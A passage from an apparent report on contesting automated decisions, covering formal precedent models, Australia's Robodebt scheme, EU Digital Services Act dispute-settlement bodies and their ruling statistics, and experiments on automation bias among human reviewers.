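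Pi and colleagues could not observe operators' internal measures. If a bank's reviewer quietly counted an applicant's allowance, journalists would have had no reason to report it. But the cases show that operators with a stake in a rule will defend it by the means available to them, and the power to write a reviewer's instructions is one of those means.

When an applicant says that a bank misapplied its own policy, the bank can reasonably start with an internal reviewer. If she objects that the policy itself is unlawful or unfair, the reviewer should have a short deadline and the authority to apply the law. The applicant should be able to go to an outside arbitrator as soon as the deadline passes or the reviewer says he is bound by the policy.

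## What a ruling changes beyond the single case

When an operator loses a dispute over norms, the ruling directly corrects only the disputed decision. It may also lead the operator to reopen similar decisions, rewrite the norm or change the system, and the operator can do any of these without the others. In the loan case, for example, the arbitrator might rule that the bank must count whatever part of the disability allowance the applicant does not spend on care. That ruling would correct this applicant's decision but would not automatically reopen the decisions of other applicants who receive the allowance.

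| Effect of the ruling | Result in the loan case | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects one decision | The applicant gets her loan | Recalculate one ratio |
| Reopens similar decisions | Earlier applicants with allowances get a new assessment | Find them, write to them and reassess them |
| Changes the written norm | The policy defines income to include part of an allowance | Redraft the policy, approve it and retrain staff |
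| Changes the system | The software counts that part | Add a field to the form, then change and test the calculation |

Reopening old decisions is often the hardest part of applying a ruling. If a bank's loan software ignored applicants' allowances, it probably never recorded them, so the bank can't search its files for the people it wrongly refused. It would have to write to everyone it refused and ask whether they had allowances, and some of them will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

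A bank that rewrites its policy but leaves the software alone will keep refusing people who qualify, and each will have to complain. If it changes only the software, applicants get the right result until a reviewer consults the old manual and reverses it. The arbitrator's mandate determines whether they can order any of these wider changes.

### How one ruling can decide another

Earlier rulings can also bind later ones as precedent. Researchers in AI and law now widely use two formal accounts of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. One of them, the result model, captures *a fortiori* ("from the stronger") reasoning. If one side won a case, the same side must win any later case that is at least as strong for it on every relevant point.

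The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. CATO, an earlier program for arguing about trade secrets, had thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). Let $p$ be a precedent that the applicant won and $n$ a new case. Write $p^+$ and $n^+$ for the factors that favour the applicant in each, and $p^-$ and $n^-$ for those that favour the bank. In the definition that *When Precedents Clash* (2024) takes from Horty, the precedent applies to the new case if

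$$p^+ \subseteq n^+ \quad \text{and} \quad n^- \subseteq p^-$$

In words, the new applicant has every factor that the earlier winner had, and the bank has no factor that it lacked before.

Suppose the applicant's allowance had five years left and the agency paid it monthly. Both facts would favour her, but the bank could point out that she spent part of the allowance on care. The time left is a matter of degree, but it fits the model if "at least one year left", "at least two years left" and so on are separate factors. An allowance with eight years left then has all the time factors of one with five, and three more.

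| Later case | Compared with the precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years left, paid monthly, some spent on care | Stronger for the applicant | Must count |
| Five years left, paid monthly, none spent on care | Stronger, since the bank has lost a factor | Must count |
| Two years left, paid monthly, some spent on care | Weaker on time | Open |
| Eight years left, paid quarterly, some spent on care | Stronger on time, weaker on regularity | Open |

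"Open" means the precedent does not decide the case. The applicant with two years left may still win, but an arbitrator has to rule on her case.

Horty's other account, the reason model, gives more weight to what the arbitrator writes. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent in this model as the facts, the outcome and a reason. The reason consists of the winning side's factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. If the arbitrator wrote that five remaining years alone were enough to outweigh the care costs, the quarterly payments in the last row no longer matter, and that applicant wins too. A broad reason settles more cases, including some that the arbitrator never thought about. If the decision is a template letter that gives no reason, only the narrower result model can be applied.

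### What software can do with earlier rulings

Once the bank has a ruling, its software can check new disputes against it before referring them. Suppose 100 later disputes differ only in how long the allowance has left, spread evenly from zero to ten years. The ruling on five years settles about 50 of them. If an arbitrator then rules that an allowance with two years left does not count, that settles another 20, because anything shorter is a weaker case. A third ruling, that three years is enough, leaves about 10 disputes open. The software only compares each case with rulings that people made, without interpreting "income" itself.

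Real disputes differ in more than one respect, and a new factor can take a case outside every precedent. Suppose a later applicant has eight years left, but the agency is reviewing whether she still qualifies. The review favours the bank, and no earlier case included one, so the precedents don't settle her case. A program with no field for such reviews would wrongly treat it as settled. The bank also has an incentive to look for new factors, since each one might win it a case it would otherwise have lost.

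Arbitrators can also contradict each other. Suppose one who has not seen the five-year ruling decides that an allowance with six years left does not count, all other factors being the same. The next applicant with five years left must then win under one ruling and lose under the other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a set of cases with this defect. *When Precedents Clash* records when each court decided a case and how the courts rank, so that a program can prefer, say, the higher court's ruling. But somebody still has to decide whether rank or date matters more, which brings back the problem of priority rules. Comparing each draft ruling with the earlier ones would be better, because the arbitrator would learn of a conflict before issuing the ruling.

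A change in the law can make a consistent set of rulings obsolete. The ruling on the allowance relied on the applicant's care costs, and the EU's ban on health data in credit assessments may stop lenders from considering those costs. The factors in the database would not change when the ban took effect, so the software would go on applying the ruling. The bank therefore needs to record which norm each ruling rests on and withdraw the ruling when that norm changes.

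All of this holds only if later decision makers can read the earlier rulings and have to follow them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, they could not read the rulings and did not have to follow them.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a government scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. The main public account is the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). Most of the chronology below follows a summary of the report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released.

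Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The scheme averaged a person's earnings across the period and treated the average as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, averaging would produce an apparent overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. She would actually owe nothing, because she earned nothing while claiming.

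The tax records and the division could both be correct, so checking them would not have helped her. The dispute was over whether an average alone could establish a debt. According to a later head of Human Services, the department's chief counsel argued that officials could rely on the best evidence available, and that recipients had a chance to update their information. The commission replied that the evidence must actually support the decision. Averaging was legitimate where other evidence showed that a person's income had been steady.

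Officials had warnings before the scheme began. In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services found that year that just over 95% of such debts differed from the manually calculated amount. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. A manual version of the scheme started in July 2015, and the online system followed a year later.

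Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members reconsidered the whole decision, and from 2016 some members set aside averaged debts. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled against the scheme four more times that year. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The commission found too little evidence to infer that the government was trying to avoid scrutiny.

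Human Services did not appeal Carney's ruling. Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of appeals, admitted to the commission that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She did send the chief counsel summaries of tribunal cases, and the May 2017 summary stated that there were no grounds to appeal the March ruling. Bundy accepted that the decision not to appeal amounted to an admission that Carney was right, but the department kept averaging.

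The commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. (The minister Bill Shorten gave the larger figure as 424 in Parliament, according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) About a fifth of these 545 rulings therefore favored the department. The commission also examined the reasons and found that the 114, unlike Carney's ruling, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. A program that compared only outcomes would have found a conflict but missed this difference in reasoning.

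### Why the rulings did not spread

The tribunal heard these cases in its first tier, where hearings were private and decisions unpublished. A recipient who received a debt notice in 2018 could not cite Carney's ruling because she had no way to find it. If the department had appealed to the second tier, the case would have become public. It therefore had a strong reason to accept losing individual debts rather than expose the entire scheme to scrutiny.

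A tribunal ruling also settled only the case before it. The commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, tracking the legal principles in them or raising important ones with senior officials. So people who appealed had their debts corrected, but the department reopened nobody else's and left its policy and software in place.

Other safeguards failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had been changed in response to the advice. The Ombudsman's report gave weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

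Carney published an article criticising the scheme in 2018. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft that August concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued.

Lawsuits by individual recipients eventually made the government change its policy. In February 2019 a recipient, Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it within days. The commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. By October, after an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's barrister advised that it had no properly arguable defence to her claim. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government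 announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaging.

A class action began the same day, and the government settled it in 2020. The government also decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the settlement reimbursed about 430,000 debts worth more than A$720 million and included almost A$112 million in compensation. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

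### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The commission recommended that both departments identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such rulings even when they are made at first instance. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and business rules open to scrutiny by independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

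The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish any decision that its president considers significant for its conclusion of law or its implications for policy. A new panel can hear important cases and issue guidance decisions, which the tribunal's non-judicial members must take into account. This duty is weaker than the strict constraint in Horty's models, but it gives one ruling some force in the next case. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing and can report systemic problems to ministers. Parliament re-established the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole system of review.

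The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies respond to tribunal decisions. Services Australia, which took over from Human Services, now checks each incoming decision for wider implications. But none of the four analysed the cases they settled, and up to 81% of cases about benefits settle at second review. A settlement can give the applicant everything she asked for and leave no ruling for others to use. The agencies also told the Ombudsman that they rarely started test cases, which are chosen to clarify an uncertain point of law.

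A 2024 dispute showed how much discretion agencies still had. In August, shortly before it was abolished, the old tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, a different method of spreading earnings across fortnights. The ruling was public and Social Services had clearly read it, yet in October the department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own interpretation of the law. Publication had removed the secrecy that protected Robodebt, but it did not oblige the department to follow the ruling.

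The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) also investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to BTW Media, it found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and no corrupt conduct by the other four. The findings were made on the civil standard of proof and are not criminal convictions.

### Individual rulings and systemic repair

Robodebt gives some support to the view that individual rulings distract from repairing the system. The tribunal issued 431 rulings against averaging, roughly one for every thousand of the about 430,000 debts the government eventually repaid. A single decision to stop averaging in 2017 would have achieved far more than another thousand hearings. Individual victories may have helped the scheme survive by removing the people most willing to fight it. On this view, a bank should spend less on arbitrators and more on auditing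 its policies.

Rulings also happen only when someone complains. In a 2015 pilot of Robodebt, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Even a serious fault would produce few rulings if it mainly affected such people, and an audit would be more likely to find it.

The usual reply is that complaints expose faults that nobody else has a reason to look for. This is convincing in the loan case. An auditor who tested the bank's software against its policy would find that it applied the 40% limit correctly. The auditor would not find the problem in repayment records either, because the bank has none for people it refused. The applicant notices that the definition of income is questionable because the bank used it to refuse her a loan.

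Robodebt is weaker support for this reply than it might seem, because the government's own lawyers had identified the fault in 2014, but no one inside the government could force a decision. Officials could leave a law firm's advice in draft. In March 2019 the head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report. Officials had much less control over litigants. The department could cancel one woman's debt to try to end her case, but another woman sued four months later.

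Audits and individual rulings therefore serve different purposes, and an operator needs both, along with a rule that connects them. When a ruling rests on the meaning or validity of a norm, the operator should either appeal it or apply it to everyone in the same position within a fixed period. In a 2021 judgment that the Ombudsman quotes, the Federal Court similarly said that much hardship could have been avoided if the government had either heeded the tribunal or appealed.

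This duty should not apply to every ruling an organization loses. The Ombudsman found that agencies usually carry out a ruling without appealing, even when they disagree with it, if it depends on one person's facts. That is sensible. A bank need not rewrite its lending policy because an arbitrator misread a payslip. But if the arbitrator has written that the policy's definition of income is unlawful, the bank should not be allowed to pay one applicant and refuse the next on the same ground.

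## Independent review of content moderation in the European Union

Bodies independent of the platforms review social media decisions in the European Union, and together they have handled tens of thousands of disputes. A platform is free to reject any of their rulings, whereas the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could cancel a recipient's debt, even if the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The European bodies are still probably the largest working example of outside human review of decisions that software often makes.

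Article 21 of the Digital Services Act created the scheme. By June 2026 national regulators had certified nine bodies in eight member states, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin and User Rights in Berlin, have published enough to compare. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

### From removal to ruling

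A case starts with a platform's decision, which the platform has to record. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, an entry in the EU's public database, concerns a text posted on 18 May 2026. Software found the text and made the decision. The platform relied on its own rules and entered "N/A" in the field for whether the content is illegal.

The user can complain to the platform under Article 20, which requires qualified staff to supervise the response. She can also skip this step, because Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* encourage an internal complaint but do not require one. A platform therefore can't use a slow complaints process to keep her from an outside arbitrator.

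The outside body needs a certificate from a national regulator. The European Commission lists the conditions, which include independence from platforms and users, financial and otherwise, expertise in the relevant law or platform rules, and pay that does not depend on who wins. A certificate lasts at most five years, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *DSC certifies first national dispute settlement body for online platforms* (2024) announced the regulator's first certificate, for User Rights, which began with disputes about TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (2024) asks applicants for evidence on their independence, expertise, fees and procedure. Appeals Centre Europe holds an Irish certificate.

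Platforms pay for each ruling, whichever side wins. The Appeals Centre's rules also let it charge adult users €5, refunded if they win, but its later report describes submitting a dispute as free.

That report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), includes the case of a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the photos, and the photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025. Users submit disputes through a web form, with a statement of up to 3,500 characters and the platform's reference number for the decision, or a username and link if there is no number. The Appeals Centre then asks the platform for the post, the reasons for its decision and the policy it applied. If the platform does not provide the post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default ruling in the user's favour.

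In this case, the reviewers did see the photo. Both nipples were blurred, as Meta's policy requires, so the Appeals Centre overturned the removal. It recommended restoring the photo and showing it only to adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. The published summary does not show whether Meta had overlooked the blurring, which would be an error of fact, or had read its own policy more strictly, which would be a dispute over norms.

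The average ruling took 65 days, against a target of 90 and a limit of 180 for complex disputes. But the procedure gives users little opportunity to argue about norms. The rules provide for one statement from the user and do not mention a chance to answer the platform's reasons. Reviewers may also uphold a removal under a policy the platform did not cite, so a photographer could show that a photo complied with the nudity policy and still lose under a rule that neither side had raised.

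### Which norms the bodies apply

Article 21 does not specify which norms the bodies should apply. *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (Gradoni and Ortolani, 2025) sets out three options: the platform's terms, the national law that governs the contract, and fundamental rights.

Suppose a platform's terms forbid any image of a terrorist group's flag, even in news coverage. A teacher photographs a march where one marcher is carrying the flag, and the platform removes her photo. An arbitrator who applies only the terms upholds the removal. One who applies contract law must decide whether the ban is an unfair term in a consumer contract, probably under the law of the country where she lives. One who applies fundamental rights must decide whether removing a picture of a public event restricts her freedom of expression more than the ban's aim requires. The teacher has a good chance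 of winning under that last standard.

An arbitrator can apply a platform's own terms quickly, and the platform can hardly object to its own rules. This approach also suits the caseload, since platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. But the platform wrote those terms and can give itself as much discretion as it likes. An arbitrator limited to those terms is in the same position as a bank's reviewer who may apply only the lending policy. Platform terms are also often vague, so the arbitrator needs another standard to interpret them.

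National law would supply a standard for reviewing moderation decisions, but it differs across the 27 member states, and consumer law mostly covers matters such as defective goods. Fundamental rights deal with speech directly, but lawyers developed them to restrain states, and nobody knows whether a review body could balance them consistently across tens of thousands of disputes a year.

Gradoni and Ortolani favour rulings based on fundamental rights, partly because a platform may find them embarrassing to ignore. A better reason is that Article 14(4) of the Act requires platforms to enforce their terms with due regard to fundamental rights, so an arbitrator who looks only at the terms leaves out a norm that binds the platform. *Fundamental Rights in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement under the Digital Services Act* proposes a full balancing exercise for political speech, account suspensions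 and other high-impact cases, and a lighter check for routine ones to keep the work manageable.

At Appeals Centre Europe, a first reviewer applies the platform's content policies. A second reviewer consults a wider "Normative Framework" only if those policies do not settle the dispute. This framework consists of the platform's values, principles and exceptions, read in the light of European and international human rights. As Gradoni and Ortolani point out, rights can therefore help to interpret the platform's terms but apparently cannot override them. The Appeals Centre does not consider whether a post is illegal. For the flag photo, it would probably look for an exception in the platform's stated values.

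User Rights treats fundamental rights as its primary benchmark and platforms' terms as a secondary one. Its reviewers can use a collection kept by Open Terms Archive, which checks the terms twice a day, to find the version in force at the time of a complaint.

In practice the two bodies may differ less than their rules suggest. The Irish news site Gript reports a July 2025 decision by User Rights about a German-language TikTok video in which a man told Syrians living in Germany, after the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, that it was "time to say goodbye". A viewer reported the video, but TikTok left it up. User Rights found that the video broke TikTok's hate speech policy because it implied that Syrian immigrants were collectively criminal and economically dependent.

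This was a dispute over norms because both sides could watch the same video and disagree about where political opinion ends and hatred begins. The passages Gript quotes rest on TikTok's policy and address freedom of expression only indirectly, in the remark that the video "lacks factual arguments regarding migration" and mocks migrants instead. That is not a strong reason by itself, since plenty of lawful political speech contains few facts. Appeals Centre Europe reached the opposite result through similar reasoning in the case of a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. It found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the ruling.

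The bodies also differ in how they explain their decisions. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with reasons. The Appeals Centre's rules guarantee an explanation only in cases that went to a second reviewer, although it said in its 2026 report that it would start to give more detail.

### Rulings on the content and default rulings

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeals processes in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. It also reports that in the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. The two rates are not directly comparable because they cover different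 periods and sets of platforms.

According to a Commission figure in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, users contested 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024. If users continued to contest removals at that rate, the outside bodies received about one dispute for every 9,000 that stayed inside the platforms.

Outside review of content moderation has grown. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. It issued 10,285 rulings. Its reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of these cases. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default rulings, issued because the platform had supplied nothing to review.

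Pooling rulings made with and without a review of the post gives a very misleading picture of how often users win. Users won 9,092 of the 10,285 rulings, or 88%, but only 59% of those in which a reviewer looked at the post. *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, an announcement carried by TechBuzz Ireland, gives a pooled figure of more than three-quarters for the Appeals Centre's first report. Similarly, User Rights ruled against the platform in 84.4% of all the proceedings it concluded but in 72.1% of those with a substantive review.

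A default ruling penalises a platform for failing to respond. No one interprets a norm in making the ruling, so courts and later arbitrators have nothing to use from it. Users who win default rulings often get nothing from them either. Most default rulings concern suspended accounts.

| The user's complaint | Disputes in scope | Rulings after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those rulings |
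|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post that the user reported | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The rates also vary widely by policy. These figures again leave out default rulings.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
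|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 22 of 36 (61%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
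| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |

Of the 2,907 rulings, 1,433 concerned reported hate speech that a platform had left up. Without those cases, the overall overturn rate falls from 59% to 48%. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or for better reporting on minorities brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up, and they won 68% of them. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which disputes a few experienced complainants chose to submit.

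### What platforms do with a ruling

A platform must engage with the body "in good faith" but does not have to follow its ruling. Appeals Centre Europe does not consistently receive information about what happens after it rules. It sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026, a media organisation submitted a dispute over a TikTok video that used AI to attribute false statements about the war in Ukraine to a newsreader. The Appeals Centre ruled that TikTok should remove the video, but it was still online in mid-April.

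User Rights systematically questions platforms, and Eder and colleagues describe two measures based on the answers. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should. The rate was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta. It includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change.

The second measure, which matters more to complainants, is how often they get what they asked for. The rate was 69% at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but below 7% at Meta. This contrast is relevant to the argument that platforms will respect rulings based on fundamental rights, because User Rights took the same approach to TikTok and Meta. The outcome seems to have depended far more on the platform than on the choice of norm.

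Some of these successes came without a ruling. User Rights first sends the complaint to the platform, which can reverse its decision at once. Such reversals settled 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. This is quick and cheap for the user, but like the settlements in Australian benefit cases, it produces no reasoned ruling.

Rulings may still have an effect through regulators. The Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 mentions following these rulings as one way to do so. In 2026 the Appeals Centre gave the Commission and national regulators case examples from the three organisations for a yearly report on such risks. *DSA tracker #10*, by datalawgy, quotes that report as naming dispute bodies among its sources. Each ruling deals with a single post and makes no general observations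 about policy, so someone else has to identify patterns across rulings.

Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, selects a small number of disputes about Meta's platforms to review. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on posts but not its policy recommendations. According to Gradoni and Ortolani, the Board ranks international human rights law above Meta's terms, so it can find fault with a rule as well as with how Meta applied it.

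In 2021 the Board reviewed an Instagram post about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which Meta had removed by mistake and then restored. It recommended that Meta tell users when a government request led to a removal. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that the company now gives users more detail when it restricts a post after a formal government report. The case thus changed how Meta treats many later users, although Meta could have refused the recommendation. The Board is hardly a remedy for a user whose post has just been removed, because it will almost certainly not choose her case. Meta's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) responds to a January decision on four cases about posts from the previous July and August.

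### Objections to the scheme

Platforms have given several reasons for withholding content. YouTube said that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Posts and account records can contain other people's information, so the concern is fair, though it is weaker when the author of a removed post has asked for the review. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the Appeals Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes by August 2025. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and the Centre received its first YouTube content. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

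Platforms say that Article 21 does not cover many account suspensions because they punish behaviour and not content. The ODS Network's *Position Paper Request for Regulatory Guidance*, written for the dispute bodies, replies that a user usually loses an account after several strikes, each based on a particular post that a reviewer could examine. This argument is convincing for suspensions based on strikes, but would be less so for an account that sent thousands of identical friend requests and posted nothing. The dispute bodies cannot authoritatively settle this disagreement over which norm applies, and platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are negotiating recommendations on best practice instead.

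The fees raise a suspicion of bias because users choose the body and platforms pay it, so a body that often rules for users could attract more cases and more income. The ban on linking members' pay to outcomes helps, but the organisation itself still earns more when it handles more cases. Regulators can limit the fees. The German regulator capped those of User Rights and keeps them under review, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Appeals Centre upheld the platform in 69% of its rulings on reported misinformation and about two-thirds of those on suspended accounts, which suggests that it does not simply side with whoever complains.

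Gradoni and Ortolani have the opposite worry, that platforms could back rival bodies and use them to promote favourable readings of vague rules. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board also provided substantial start-up money for the Appeals Centre. In disputes over reported hate speech, the Appeals Centre overturned TikTok's decisions in 83% of cases, Instagram's in 74% and Facebook's in 61%. In disputes over removed posts, it overturned Facebook's decisions most often. Neither pattern proves that the Appeals Centre favours or disfavours Meta, because different people complained about different posts on each platform.

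User Rights rules against platforms 72.1% of the time, compared with 59% for the Appeals Centre when it reviews the substance of a dispute. The difference could come from the bodies' norms, reviewers or cases. A fair test would send the same 200 disputes to both. Users cannot do this because the Appeals Centre will not take a dispute that another body is handling or has resolved, but regulators could arrange it. Until someone does, users have no good way to tell whether it matters which of the two they choose.

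Few people know that they have a choice. The Appeals Centre has called the bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret". Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) asks every national regulator to set up a web page about them. Platforms have a legal duty to tell users. Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that people do bring disputes once they hear of the option. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, though part of that growth came from accepting new kinds of dispute and from organisations that submit in bulk.

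People who know about the scheme may still struggle to use it. The German organisation HateAid supports people attacked online. Its *Rights without reach* (2025) reports that these people often cannot exercise their rights effectively. It describes incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure.

The high overturn rates cover only decisions that somebody contested, so they do not support critics' broader claim that nobody can apply the rules properly. TikTok (2025) claims 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, when it removed 27.8 million items. If the remaining 0.8% were all wrongful removals, there would be about 222,000 of them. The Appeals Centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed over a later, partly overlapping year. This result is compatible with TikTok's claim but does not confirm it.

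The overturn rates for each policy are more useful. On restricted goods, the Appeals Centre overturned most removals and none of the decisions to leave posts up. Platforms seem to be applying that rule too strictly, at least in the cases people contest, and could relax it. On fraud, the Appeals Centre overturned most removals and most decisions to leave posts up. Stricter enforcement would catch more of the scams that platforms now leave up but would also remove more legitimate posts. The fraud rule may be too vague to apply, or platforms may be applying a clear rule carelessly. The overturn rates don't show which explanation is right, and finding out would require reading the reasons for the rulings, which most of the Appeals Centre's users have not been receiving.

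## How well human reviewers correct automated decisions

Laws and procedures for human review assume that a person will notice when software has decided wrongly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared that assumption with the research then available and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He found three approaches in 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require a human to keep discretion over the final decision. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defines it precisely.

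Green cites evidence that human reviewers fail in two ways. Some defer too much to the software. London police supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Others override the software and make the outcome worse. American judges often overrode tools that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which inflated detention rates. Explanations of the software's recommendations did not reliably help, and in some studies they increased people's trust in wrong ones. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, but he considers it an exception.

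He also argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame to front-line staff. He wants agencies to publish a written justification, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt an algorithm. A bank could do the same, but in the loan case its reviewers would catch the wages-only definition of income only if one of them thought of disability allowances at that stage.

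### Experiments with wrong advice

A reviewer's judgement is independent if she would reach the same result whatever the software had decided. Experiments usually test this by planting errors in a system's advice and counting how many people catch them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

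| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%,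 a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If scores fell only on the three flawed cases, they fell by about 28 points on each. Using the tool was voluntary, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Other medical studies also found lower accuracy when the software was wrong, but the size of the drop varied. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

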